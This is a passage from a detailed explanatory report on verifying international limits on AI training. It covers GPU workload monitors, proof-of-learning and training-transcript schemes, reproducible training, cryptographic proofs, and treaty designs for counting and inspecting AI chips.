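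Both classifiers learned from examples of training, so they can miss training that is disguised in a new way. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead used a monitor that learns only what the owner's declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. On one H200 running a small model, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

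This monitor depends on an initial recording that contains only the declared work. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches that set the alarm level, the monitor missed one kind of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. An owner who could add a minute and a half of training to the initial recording could therefore hide that kind of training from the monitor.

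Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) make the fewest assumptions about trust. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, they look for signs of heavy use in timing and memory measurements without trusting either the chip's firmware or the host computer.

None of these methods identifies the model a chip is training. To check compliance with a rule about training data or a model's abilities, the Verifier would still need snapshots or something similar. But a reliable classifier could show which chips should have logged their weights.

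### Exempted chips

Shavit concluded that without a reliable classifier, owners would have to be allowed to keep some chips free of the logging firmware. Universities and small research projects might also need exemptions, because compliance would cost them too much. The system could then guarantee only that no forbidden run had taken place on the chips the Prover allowed the Verifier to monitor. Shavit hoped that Verifiers would use their leverage to bring more chips under monitoring over time.

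If an owner of 100,000 H100s could exempt even a tenth of them, the exempt chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in less than ten months at Meta's rate. The 75 inspections a year would not detect this run, however carefully the inspectors worked.

Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the need for exemptions. Owners could move other computing to ordinary processors, or let the Verifier rerun random parts of it to confirm that it was what they claimed. If the work is not secret, the Verifier could look at it directly.

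Shavit suggested limiting the connections between exempt chips so that they could not work together on a large run. A later version of this idea would allow fast links only within a fixed group of approved chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates such on-chip limits as "speculative". Nobody has published an analysis of how slow the links would have to be to prevent advanced training without ruining legitimate scientific work. Developers are also learning to train with less communication between chips, and have trained models with up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections.

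### Owners who pool their chips

Several owners could each contribute a small part of their chips to one run. Suppose ten companies, each with 100,000 H100s, split a run of 10^26 FLOP equally. Each would contribute about 317 chips, and a Verifier that made 75 inspections a year at only one of the companies would have a 20 percent chance of finding the run. Making 75 inspections a year at each of the ten would bring the chance back to about 90 percent.

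Shavit proposed the same remedy on a global scale, with an international Verifier that treats all chip owners as a single owner. This matters most when a government can order its companies to take part. The estimate of 232 inspectors covers every chip in the world for the same reason.

The registry and the extra inspections need no new technology, but every relevant government must take part. Seferis and Fist argued in 2025 that cloud companies could detect a customer splitting a training run among them. Rahman and Tajdari point out that this works only if each company can recognise training on its own chips.

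### If the chipmaker helps the Prover

Shavit recommended open designs for the root of trust, but these only partly address the risk that a chipmaker hides a way to turn logging off.

Baker and colleagues examine what a Verifier would have to do if it distrusted the chip's designer. It could take a random sample of chips, strip them layer by layer, scan each layer under an electron microscope and compare the result with the declared design. It would also have to confirm that the declared design had no back door. The scans could reveal whether the designer had understated the chip's speed. A training run needs fewer chips if they are faster, so an understated speed would distort the sampling formula. The chip industry already uses these methods to investigate faults and patent disputes, but they destroy the chips and would be slow and expensive on this scale.

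Another approach does not rely on the AI chip. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose devices that hash all data entering and leaving a data centre. The Prover keeps the data and the Verifier keeps the hashes. Later, the Verifier picks some hashes at random, and the Prover must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the declared work and compares the results. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

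The two sides do not have to trust the same processor. A passive optical splitter lets the Prover see exactly what the Verifier receives, and both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs, so neither can choose them to hide a message. A back door in the AI chips would matter less because the chips do not produce the evidence. The system aims to stop the Prover from getting the results of a hidden training run out of the building, but it would not directly detect the run itself. It also needs physical monitoring to ensure there is no other connection. Cankaya and colleagues have designed the device but not built it. They estimate a demonstration would take a small team of engineers a few months.

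### Whether anyone has built a logger

No AI chip is publicly known to log its weights as Shavit described. In April 2026, Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and put the combination of snapshots and training records in the category "requires R&D", for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of weight logging on chips as medium and expected it to take one to five years. They also thought it was probably worth trying on existing chips, even without strong security.

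The closest existing tool may be one in which a chip signs a statement that particular code and data produced a particular model. Baker and colleagues describe these certificates and report that a limited open-source version appeared in 2023. A Prover can choose which models to certify, but Shavit's logger is meant to catch models the Prover would rather not disclose. It therefore has to run all the time, whether or not the owner wants it to.

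In a 2023 essay in Asterisk, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity proposed that developers register large runs in advance and that regulators use snapshots to check that the actual run matched the registered one. The employee warned that the method still had open research problems, might leak trade secrets and could make compliance too expensive. The essay recommended reporting rules and customer checks as measures that governments could introduce immediately.

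Time is another obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would take another four years to come into use. Replacing the old chips sooner would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

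## Proving which training run produced a model

A shard of weights from an inspected chip is a list of numbers that could belong to almost any model, so the Verifier can use it only after connecting it to a training run. Each update in a run follows from the previous weights, the settings and the next batch of data, with a little hardware noise. Shavit called the Prover's record of a run its training transcript. It has to include the order in which the model received the data, the random seed (a number from which software generates its random choices) and checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights saved at intervals. If the Verifier can establish that the recorded training produced the shard, it knows the run's compute, its data and the complete model.

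The Verifier can't simply repeat the run and compare the results. Repeating every run would take as much computing power as all the developers originally used. The Prover would also have to reveal its secrets, and hardware noise would make the second run diverge from the first. Even a perfect match might not prove that the reported run produced the model, because the Prover could have constructed a false transcript that ends at the same shard.

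### Proof-of-learning

Computer scientists had already studied a similar problem for another purpose. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, wanted a way to settle disputes over who had trained a model. A thief who copies the finished weights doesn't have the intermediate ones, so whoever can show a convincing path from random numbers to the finished model is probably the owner. Their method has five steps:

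1. During training, the Prover saves a checkpoint every *k* updates. It also records the settings and which data it used for each update, with a hash of that data.
2. The Verifier tests whether the starting weights look random. The test is sensitive. One small image-recognition network failed it after an average of seven updates, and a larger one after a single update.
3. The Verifier measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and selects the largest moves in each pass through the data. Honest training tends to proceed in small steps, so a forger's shortcut is likely to appear as a large one.
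4. For each selected segment, the Verifier loads the first checkpoint, retrains for *k* updates on the recorded data, and obtains its own version of the second checkpoint.
5. The Verifier accepts the segment if the distance between the reported and the recomputed weights is no more than a tolerance, *δ*.

The Verifier can choose how much to spend. Checking one segment in fifty costs about 2 percent of the original training.

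Developers often start training from an existing model instead of random weights. Jia and colleagues then require a proof for that model too, and for each model before it, back to a random start. Otherwise, a thief could train a stolen model a little further and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky starting point.

### Why the weights never match exactly

The tolerance is necessary because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. A machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers for the sum of 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. An AI chip splits long sums among thousands of parallel units, and the order in which it combines their results can change from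 one run to the next. Other types of chip split the work differently. The errors are tiny, but they can grow during training because each update builds on the last.

Jia and colleagues measured how quickly the errors grow. They trained a small image network for 78,000 updates, then repeated the run with the same data, starting weights and settings. The second model ended up 96 percent as far from the first as an independently trained model would be, so comparing the final weights was useless. When they repeated one update at a time, the error was only about 0.1 percent of that distance. Many developers already save a checkpoint after each pass through the data, and checkpoints at that interval were close enough together for a useful comparison.

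The tolerance has to be larger than the noise, or honest Provers will fail, and much smaller than the distance between unrelated models. But any tolerance also allows a forger some error. Software settings that make the arithmetic more repeatable reduced the error over the full run to 57 percent for the small network. They also slowed training, lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point and didn't help a larger network.

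Jia and colleagues argued that forging a proof would take at least as much computation as honest training. But later papers presented false proofs that passed the original checks.

### Proof of training transcript

An arms control Verifier needs something stricter, which Shavit called a proof of training transcript. It consists of rules the Prover must follow while training and reporting, and a procedure the Verifier uses to check the result. The procedure should almost always accept the true transcript and reject one with substantially different data or settings.

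Shavit rates such a scheme by the most computing the Verifier's check can take and the least computing anyone would need to turn the true transcript into a false one with a real chance of passing. In a good scheme, verification takes little computing and forgery takes so much that nobody would try it.

Proving which training run produced a model is harder than proof-of-learning because a dishonest Prover has advantages that a model thief lacks. The thief has only the finished weights and gains nothing if a forgery costs more than training. The Prover has the true transcript, which it can alter, and might be willing to pay twice the cost of a forbidden run to keep that run hidden. The Verifier also sees only one shard of the model, so a false transcript has to match the real model only there. Shavit thought this would not make forgery much easier, because the Prover would have to invent the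 rest of the model and a believable training history for it, but offered only an intuition to support this.

Shavit left the design of a provably secure scheme to others and suggested three partial remedies:

- **Fixed random starting weights.** A public formula would generate the starting weights from a short seed, so the Verifier could generate them again. This would also stop a Prover from reporting one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last had ended, to stay below a compute threshold.
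- **Committing to the data in advance.** The chip's firmware would log a hash of the data and settings before training began. At that point the Prover cannot know which weights the run will pass through or when the chip will take a snapshot, so it cannot prepare a false history that leads there. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend this to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, because the data does not yet exist.
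- **Undisclosed tests.** The Prover has to submit its transcript without knowing how the Verifier will examine it. The Verifier could build up a secret collection of tests, as the IAEA keeps some of its detection methods secret.

Secret tests could deter a Prover that cares about appearing compliant, even if no single test is reliable. But they give little assurance to outsiders, who cannot judge how good the tests are.

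### Checking secrets without seeing them

A transcript contains almost everything a developer wants to protect, so Shavit proposed that the two sides agree on a trusted cluster, a set of AI chips with no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. A third party could run it, or both sides could oversee it together.

The Prover first gives the Verifier only hashes of its settings, data and checkpoints, perhaps with a few harmless figures such as the distance between checkpoints. The Verifier uses these to choose which segments to test. The Prover then loads the real files into the cluster. The cluster confirms that they match the hashes, retrains the chosen segments and compares the result with the shard from the inspected chip. The Verifier learns only whether the transcript passed. If it did, the same cluster can run programs that check whether the training followed the rules,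 for example by searching a sample of the data for code that attacks computers, or by giving the finished model an agreed test.

The Verifier has to trust the cluster to compute correctly. The Prover has to trust that nothing leaks, so it would probably insist on reading every program that accesses its weights. That would make it hard to keep the tests secret.

The cluster would also be expensive. At the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3, 1,000 H100s would need about a month to retrain 1 percent of a 10^26 FLOP run. The chips alone would cost $30 million at $30,000 each. Shavit thought each type of AI chip might need its own cluster, because different chips round differently, and warned that such clusters could be hard to maintain. To leave less work for the neutral machines, the Verifier might ask the Prover to repeat a segment in the Prover's own data centre and supply checkpoints that are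 closer together.

Developers would have to store the checkpoints until an inspection. The weights of Meta's largest Llama 3 model fill 810 gigabytes. Common training methods also keep two more numbers for each weight, which a Verifier needs to resume training. If each of these extra numbers takes four bytes, a single checkpoint takes about 4 terabytes. Shavit expected developers to accept a total overhead of 1 percent much more readily than 20 percent.

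### Experiments on language models

Four months after the original design, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested part of it on real models in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). They tried to verify the data used to train a model but not all of its settings, and assumed a Verifier that could see everything and keep it secret.

Their main new test relies on short-term memorisation. Just after training on a passage, a language model predicts it better than similar text it has never seen, and the advantage then fades. Choi and colleagues measured the effect as:

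*memorisation = average error on unseen text − error on the passage*

If a transcript is true, this number should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the passage. The Verifier can look for the jump without retraining the model, by running the saved checkpoints on a small sample of the data.

Their method also fixes the starting weights and the order of the data by deriving both from a seed, which the Prover calculates from a hash of the entire dataset and a random number it chooses. Changing a single character in one document produces a completely different order. After training on one dataset, a Prover would therefore need an impractical amount of guessing to find another that fits the same checkpoints.

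Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million weights, on 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates. They also examined published checkpoints from the Pythia family of models, which had between 70 million and 1 billion weights. They then simulated several kinds of false report on GPT-2:

| False report | What the tests found |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints from two different runs, joined together | The weights jumped at the join, and later checkpoints showed no memory of the earlier data |
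| Artificial checkpoints inserted to smooth over such a jump | The memorisation pattern was missing, even in a 1 percent sample of the data |
| Undeclared extra data in one segment (50 percent more web text, or 5 percent computer code) | The memorisation test found nothing, but the weights moved unusually far, and retraining the segment exposed the difference |
| Declared data that the model never received (5, 50 or 95 percent of a segment) | A 1 percent sample distinguished honest segments from even the smallest omission |

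The new tests use 1.3 percent of the original training compute, not counting any retraining. The memorisation effect was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging for use on frontier models, but the effect weakened towards the end of training.

Undeclared data is the hardest case because the Verifier doesn't know what to test for. Choi and colleagues acknowledged that their methods would miss a modest addition of data confined to a few segments. The methods therefore can't rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a developer can plant with very little data. This matters more for a rule that bans a particular kind of dangerous data than for a rule about total compute, because a small addition barely changes the total.

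The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, a limitation that *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes too. This gap matters more now that developers spend significant compute on reasoning training, much of which is reinforcement learning.

The GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, counting six operations per weight for each token. A run of 10^26 FLOP is about 15 million times larger.

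### Training that others can repeat exactly

If two computers always produced identical results, the Verifier could set the tolerance to zero. Retraining a segment would then reveal even a small amount of undeclared data. The trusted cluster could also use different chips from the Prover's.

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) reproduced training runs exactly across three types of Nvidia graphics chip. The trainer calculates at higher precision than necessary, rounds the results, and gives the auditor a record of the rounding decisions to follow. Their largest model was a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights.

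By September 2026, the company Gensyn had trained a model more than ten times that size. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe it in *OPEN-1B*. The model has 1.61 billion weights, and anyone can repeat each of its training updates, bit for bit, on an Nvidia chip, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer. Their software makes this possible by fixing the order of every addition and making all hardware follow the same rounding conventions. They published the data, a hash for each update and a checkpoint for every 100 updates. No ordinary computer could replay the whole run, so they rely on many volunteers to check separate updates, and any update that nobody repeats remains unverified.

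Training took 29.5 days on 48 H100s and ran 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than it would have with standard software, depending on the number of chips. The run processed about 400 billion tokens and used roughly 4 × 10^21 FLOP, one 25,000th of 10^26. No frontier developer would voluntarily accept even a 5.2-fold slowdown, which would stretch a six-month training run to more than two and a half years or require about five times as many chips to finish on time.

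Two months later, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, reported a much smaller slowdown for training with 4-bit numbers. These numbers have so few digits that a chip can usually add their products without rounding, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. The software checks when this is true, which takes little computation, and recalculates the other results exactly. In a test of 200 updates, a model with 8 billion weights came out identical on AMD and Nvidia chips. On models of 8 to 14 billion weights, the method added 11.8 to 60.5 percent to the time per update with larger inputs, and up to 77.3 percent with smaller ones. These figures come from short tests, and a full training run has many thousands of updates.

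Making a run repeatable adds less overhead if it only has to repeat on the same kind of chips in the same arrangement, and developers already do this because it helps them find errors. Rhyner and colleagues cite an overhead of 2 percent for Megatron Core, Nvidia's training software. *DASH* (2026) reports that speed fell by up to 37.9 percent in a less favourable case, but also describes repeatable training as increasingly standard in industry. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek made the entire training system for its V4 model repeatable. Repeatable training is therefore possible at or near frontier scale. A Verifier could use it if the trusted cluster had the same kind of chips as the Prover and could reproduce how the Prover's software divided the work.

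*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that engineers have made reinforcement learning fully reproducible, and calls exact repetition of large models "a *tractable engineering problem*". If a Verifier can regenerate a model's attempts from its weights and seed, it needn't trust the Prover's record of them. The Prover might then commit in advance to the problems and the seed instead of the data. But this would be a new scheme, and researchers would have to test it against forgery, as Choi and colleagues tested theirs.

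### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation was carried out correctly, and anyone can check it without seeing the secret inputs. Such a proof for a whole training run would remove the need for both the retraining and the trusted cluster. Shavit rejected the idea in 2023 because the methods were far too slow for long runs on models with billions of weights.

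*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single use of a finished model, because it takes far longer, often involves randomness, and each step depends on the state left by the one before. Most early systems handled only simple statistical models, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). A later system, Kaizen, could prove the training of a neural network, but *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that it needed about 15 minutes for each update of VGG-11, an image-recognition network from 2014. At that rate, proving the 18,000 updates in the GPT-2 experiment would take more than six months.

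Besides being slow, these proofs reveal the training method, which is often a trade secret. They can hide the data and the weights, but *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* points out that the checking procedure has to include the training method.

Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove a training run by proving the finished model's test score instead. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit them. The developer then proves the score those weights achieve without revealing the weights. Producing the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, counting only the main operations. The auditor could check it in less than half a second.

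Testing the weights the developer has committed to could help enforce a limit on what a model can do, such as a maximum score on a test of offensive hacking. It would not reveal how much compute the developer used or what data went into the model. The developer could also commit to a weaker model than the one it had trained, so the Verifier would still need evidence from the chips, such as a logged snapshot, to connect the tested weights to the training run.

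## Counting and inspecting chips under a treaty

A proof of training can't expose a run on chips the Verifier doesn't know about, because nobody will ask the Prover for a transcript. Shavit relied on a registry of every chip but only outlined how to keep it accurate. Baker worked out the details in an appendix to the 2023 study of nuclear verification, describing a full system for counting and inspecting AI chips under a treaty, built mainly from methods that nuclear inspectors already use. Baker marked the system as "not a policy suggestion". It was meant to test whether methods that governments had accepted before could, in principle, keep track of AI chips.

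Under the imagined treaty, each state ensures that its AI chips have certain built-in features, including a unique identifier. It reports every AI chip, and every machine that makes them, to an international organisation. It keeps data-centre chips only in factories, data centres, storage sites and plants that destroy old chips, with a time limit on journeys between them. A state could break these rules by keeping many chips at an unreported location, or by disabling the required features on chips it had reported.

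### How a state might cheat

| Way of cheating | How inspectors might detect it |
|---|---|
| Making more chips than it reports | Sensors on the chip-making machines or their power supply, records of the materials the factory buys, monitors at the factory gates |
| Installing undeclared machines in a declared factory | Searches for extra machines, checks of the building against its plans, suppliers' sales records, monitors at the gates |
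| Building a secret factory | Satellites and other intelligence, suppliers' sales records, challenge inspections |
| Removing chips from a data centre or store | Requests to see a random sample of the listed chips, cameras |
| Diverting chips in transit | Cameras and GPS devices on the vehicles, random samples at the destination |
| Pretending to destroy old chips | Inspectors or cameras at the destruction, or a long wait beforehand so that the chips are obsolete |
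| Running an undeclared data centre | Satellites, records of data-centre equipment sales, challenge inspections |
| Hiding extra chips in a declared data centre | Counts in the server rooms, searches of other rooms, checks for secret rooms, watchers at the exits |
| Tampering with the chips | Close examination of a random sample, cameras |

Making chips in secret would be especially difficult. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A secret factory would have to buy from the same few suppliers, whose sales inspectors would be watching. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can currently build a covert factory for leading AI chips.

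Random checks like Shavit's would expose an operator who had secretly sold some chips, unless the operator could claim to have recently shipped them elsewhere. Baker therefore suggests requiring each site to keep chips for a minimum period before sending them on.

Extra chips hidden in a declared data centre need a different kind of search because they aren't on any list. Inspectors would count the chips in the server rooms, search the other rooms with instruments, and compare the building with its plans. They could leave cameras or microphones behind to detect construction work. Staff might move hidden chips from room to room ahead of the search, so some inspectors would watch the exits.

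Baker gives the least detail about tampering. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, but it is unclear how they would recognise an altered one. The 2025 attack on secure enclaves left the processor undamaged, which suggests that detecting tampering could be very hard.

### How many layers of defence

Baker counts at least five layers of defence against hidden chips. At least two measures could detect each way of getting chips to an undeclared site, and at least two more could detect chips being stored or used there. The fifth layer is information from people, through tips and interviews. If a state sent a truckload of chips to a secret data centre, cameras might record the diversion, inspectors at the declared destination might notice that the chips were missing, a satellite might spot the building, a supplier might report the sale of its equipment, and a technician might tell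 inspectors about the site.

Against tampering there are three layers, which are the inspections, the cameras and people.

If five layers each had an independent 50 percent chance of detecting a violation, a cheater would escape all of them about 3 percent of the time. Baker thinks some of the layers would each have at least a 90 percent chance. But nobody has measured these chances, and they are not independent. For example, satellite images and sales records usually only raise a suspicion, and inspectors need access to the site to settle it, so a state that can delay or refuse access weakens several layers at once.

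The measures against secret production and diversion work only if the initial list includes every chip. If a state already owned a chip when the treaty began and never declared it, inspectors can't catch it leaving a declared location, because it was never in one. They would have to find it through informants or the search for hidden data centres.

### What the inspections would cost

Baker compared the direct costs of inspection with the IAEA's costs, which states have already accepted. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 field inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. Estimates of the number of large data centres worldwide ranged from 100 to 1,000, and presumably fewer had leading AI chips. At that rate, inspectors could visit even 1,000 data centres nearly three times a year each. If the number of sites grew too quickly, governments could limit how many they authorised.

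The next question was how many chips the inspectors would have to examine. Baker used a simpler version of Shavit's sampling formula:

chips examined per year = F × log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M/N)

Here F is the number of times a year that inspectors repeat the whole check, p is the chance of detection they want, M is the number of chips needed for a serious violation, and N is the total number of chips they sample from. Baker set p at 90 percent and assumed that a violation would occupy 10,000 chips for a year, so one check a year would be enough. Baker set N at 2.5 billion, far more than the industry was making.

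With these numbers, a randomly chosen chip has a 1 in 250,000 chance of being part of the violation. The formula becomes log(0.1) ÷ log(1 − 0.000004), which is about 580,000 examinations. If a violation needed 100,000 chips, 58,000 examinations would be enough.

The IAEA verified 25,000 seals a year, and Baker estimated that its inspectors examined about 140,000 other items, assuming 250 items at each of 560 facilities, or 80 percent of the 700 under safeguards. Examining 580,000 chips would be about three and a half times as much work, if a chip takes as long to examine as a seal or a fuel rod. Baker considered this acceptable because a world with 2.5 billion AI chips would be much richer. Even at $1,000 each, the chips would cost $2.5 trillion, about as much as the world was spending on research and development.

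The real stock is much smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. With that figure for N, and assuming a violation takes 10,000 chips, the formula gives only about 4,650 examinations a year, or 56,000 if inspectors repeat the check every month.

Inspections also interrupt work. Nuclear energy sales make up 0.4 percent of world economic output, so if each plant loses two days a year to inspections, world output falls by about 0.002 percent. For AI, Baker made the extreme assumption that chips generate all of the world's output, and supposed that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day. Output would then fall by 0.006 percent, regardless of the total number of chips, because inspectors always examine about 0.023 percent of them.

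The assumption about 100 chips may be too optimistic, since thousands of chips work in step during a large training run. Meta's cluster for Llama 3 had 16,384 chips. If each examination stopped that many for a day, the loss would be about 1 percent. It would probably be far lower, because Meta's cluster recovered from 419 interruptions over 54 days. Baker also assumed that inspectors could check a factory's output without stopping production, and warned that costs could otherwise be much higher. The estimates leave out the cost of adding security features to the chips and any loss of computing speed.

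### Two conditions for success

Baker concluded that the main foreseeable problems of an AI treaty would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators had overcome, if two preparations were made first.

Researchers would have to develop secure, affordable ways of checking chips without exposing secrets. Nuclear inspections offer some encouragement, since states have allowed inspectors and cameras near secret centrifuge designs, and the IAEA reports no substantiated case in which it leaked a state's confidential information. The comparison is limited, however, because a spy who sees a centrifuge must still build one, while copying a model's weights is enough to obtain the model.

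Governments would also have to set up an incomplete system early and make its powers easy to extend. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors, but expanded during the 1960s to cover every nuclear facility that a state declared. In the 1990s, the agency quickly adopted improvements that needed only a majority vote. The Additional Protocol, which each state had to ratify, took years longer. An AI agreement that started with a few large data centres could avoid some of this delay if its members could later add sites or inspection methods by a vote.

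Baker listed other weak points in the analogy with nuclear inspections, besides the lack of an equivalent to uranium particles and the need to check software. Governments negotiated nuclear inspections after seeing what the weapons could do, while some risks from AI were still speculative, so states may tolerate less cost and intrusion. Nuclear inspectors have managed without access to most of the valuable research behind centrifuges and missiles, but nobody knows whether AI inspectors could do the same.

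Baker calls a problem manageable if at least one nuclear agreement overcame one as hard. But an AI treaty might face all of these problems together, which is harder than what any single nuclear agreement overcame.

### Later designs rely less on cameras and satellites

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart found that inspectors could start counting declared chips and installing cameras immediately, but that most other methods needed years of research. They favoured following chips through the supply chain over searching for secret data centres. One reason was that a state could use distributed training to split a forbidden run among sites with about 5,000 chips each, so the Verifier could not safely ignore smaller sites.

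They also developed the idea of limiting the links between chips, so that chips could stay in use without anyone examining their code. A very slow link out of each group of, for example, 128 chips could carry a chatbot's answers but not the large volume of updates that chips exchange in training.

The 2025 report by Baker and colleagues set a higher standard for a layer of defence. In 2023 a layer was one more chance to catch a particular kind of cheating. In 2025 it was a set of methods that could verify the whole agreement on its own, covering both the declared work and any hidden chips. The report describes six:

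- security features in the AI chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

People were the last layer of the 2023 system, but three of the six layers in the newer one rely on them. A large AI project needs many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini lists 1,254. Baker and colleagues propose regular meetings between employees and the Verifier, anonymous reporting and perhaps cash rewards. These measures need no new technology, but a state could give the forbidden work to a small, closely watched team. Automation could also reduce the number of people who know enough to expose a violation.

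The 2025 report keeps the idea of tracing chips from the factory to their destruction. Cameras, satellite images, checks of building plans and searches for undeclared clusters were central to the 2023 system, but the 2025 report lists them as "supplementary" because each is too narrow or too easy to evade. They can still make cheating riskier. For example, a state that puts a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites may have to hire one of the few companies that know how, which creates more possible informants.

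In the same month, Harack, Trager and colleagues, a group led from Oxford, also published a study, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They deliberately made the problem hard by assuming that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms would quickly reduce the compute required, that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover this work too. They concluded that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after about five years of serious effort.

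Their plan adds a neutral data centre that the rival states build and guard together, a larger version of Shavit's trusted cluster. The Prover's data centres would produce hashes using either the security features of existing chips or new devices in the network, and the neutral data centre would check them.

Harack and colleagues see little promise in adding new monitoring features to AI chips, because rivals could not fully inspect them and the new chips would take years to come into use. But they think engineers might build and install simple network devices within months, although they acknowledge many open questions about cost and scale. They also want research on data centres in containers that armies could move to undisclosed places while monitoring continued. This would relax a basic rule of the 2023 system, under which states declare where their chips are.

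### A treaty that monitors nearly every chip

The most demanding design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers believe that AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction. In November 2025 it published a draft treaty with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades.

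The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. At the speed Meta achieved, 16 H100s could finish a run of 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days but would need five years for 10^24. According to the commentary, the draft's numbers are best guesses that need further study.

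Under these limits, inspectors would have to examine far more chips, because a run of 10^24 FLOP takes only about 80 H100s working for a year. For a violation of that size among today's 20.2 million chips, Baker's formula gives about 580,000 examinations a year, the same as for 2.5 billion chips when a violation needed 10,000. That would give a 90 percent chance of detection over a year, which is slow for a treaty meant to stop a run before it finishes. The draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues relies on permanent monitoring instead. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. If they still couldn't establish what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

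The draft also addresses existing chips, the gap in the 2023 system. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary declarations because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Intelligence agencies and police would search for undeclared chips using sales records, power use, informants and challenge inspections.

The draft also restricts research that could make AI more capable or undermine the monitoring, which Baker had not proposed. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea, but argue that better algorithms would otherwise cancel out the limits on compute. Enforcing them would require governments to track thousands or tens of thousands of researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that there is no political will for the treaty today and suggest reaching it in stages.

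### Finding the chips that nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight treaty designs, including those of 2024 and 2025, and asked which part would fail first if smaller training runs were banned. They expect that inspectors could monitor known chips and track new ones even under a low limit. The search for hidden chips would fail first, because a small data centre looks much like any other building. Satellites reliably detect sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The 80 H100s that could break the draft treaty's limit in a year would use less than a hundredth of that power.

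Epoch AI's public database gives some idea of how hard it would be to count chips. It covers facilities that hold only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips, although the researchers looked only for large sites. They traced ownership for far more chips, linking 15.7 million to particular companies and 1.1 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.4 million or so belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. If 1 percent of those were H100s in a secret data centre, they could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in less than a day.

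Intelligence agencies could find more chips than researchers can using public records. Once the treaty was in force, the search would get no harder if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory. But the longer governments wait to begin that tracking, the more chips they will have to find.

### What is ready to use

In the April 2026 review of hardware mechanisms, Ansari found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. These are on-chip meters that count operations, cryptographic proofs of training, and hardware that blocks forbidden work.

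One design for a meter spreads 10,000 security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up less than 1 percent of an H100, but nobody has built a working prototype. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and software can reach them through the firmware. A hostile state could falsify them, though they may be good enough for a cooperative company.

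Ansari thinks it would be enough if nobody could break treaty hardware without leaving evidence, as with the IAEA's seals. This is more realistic than making the hardware impossible to break, but it requires inspectors who can visit the chips and know what to look for.

Ansari thinks cloud companies' billing records and rough monitoring of power use are ready to use now. Combined with chip counts and cameras, they could support the kind of limited first system that Baker recommended, but a rival government could not use them to learn what the chips were training.

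## Whether prohibited training would stay large enough to detect

Counting and sampling chips works only if the training a government wants to prevent needs a large number of them. Shavit stated this assumption explicitly in 2023 and acknowledged "intense disagreement" among researchers about how long it would hold.

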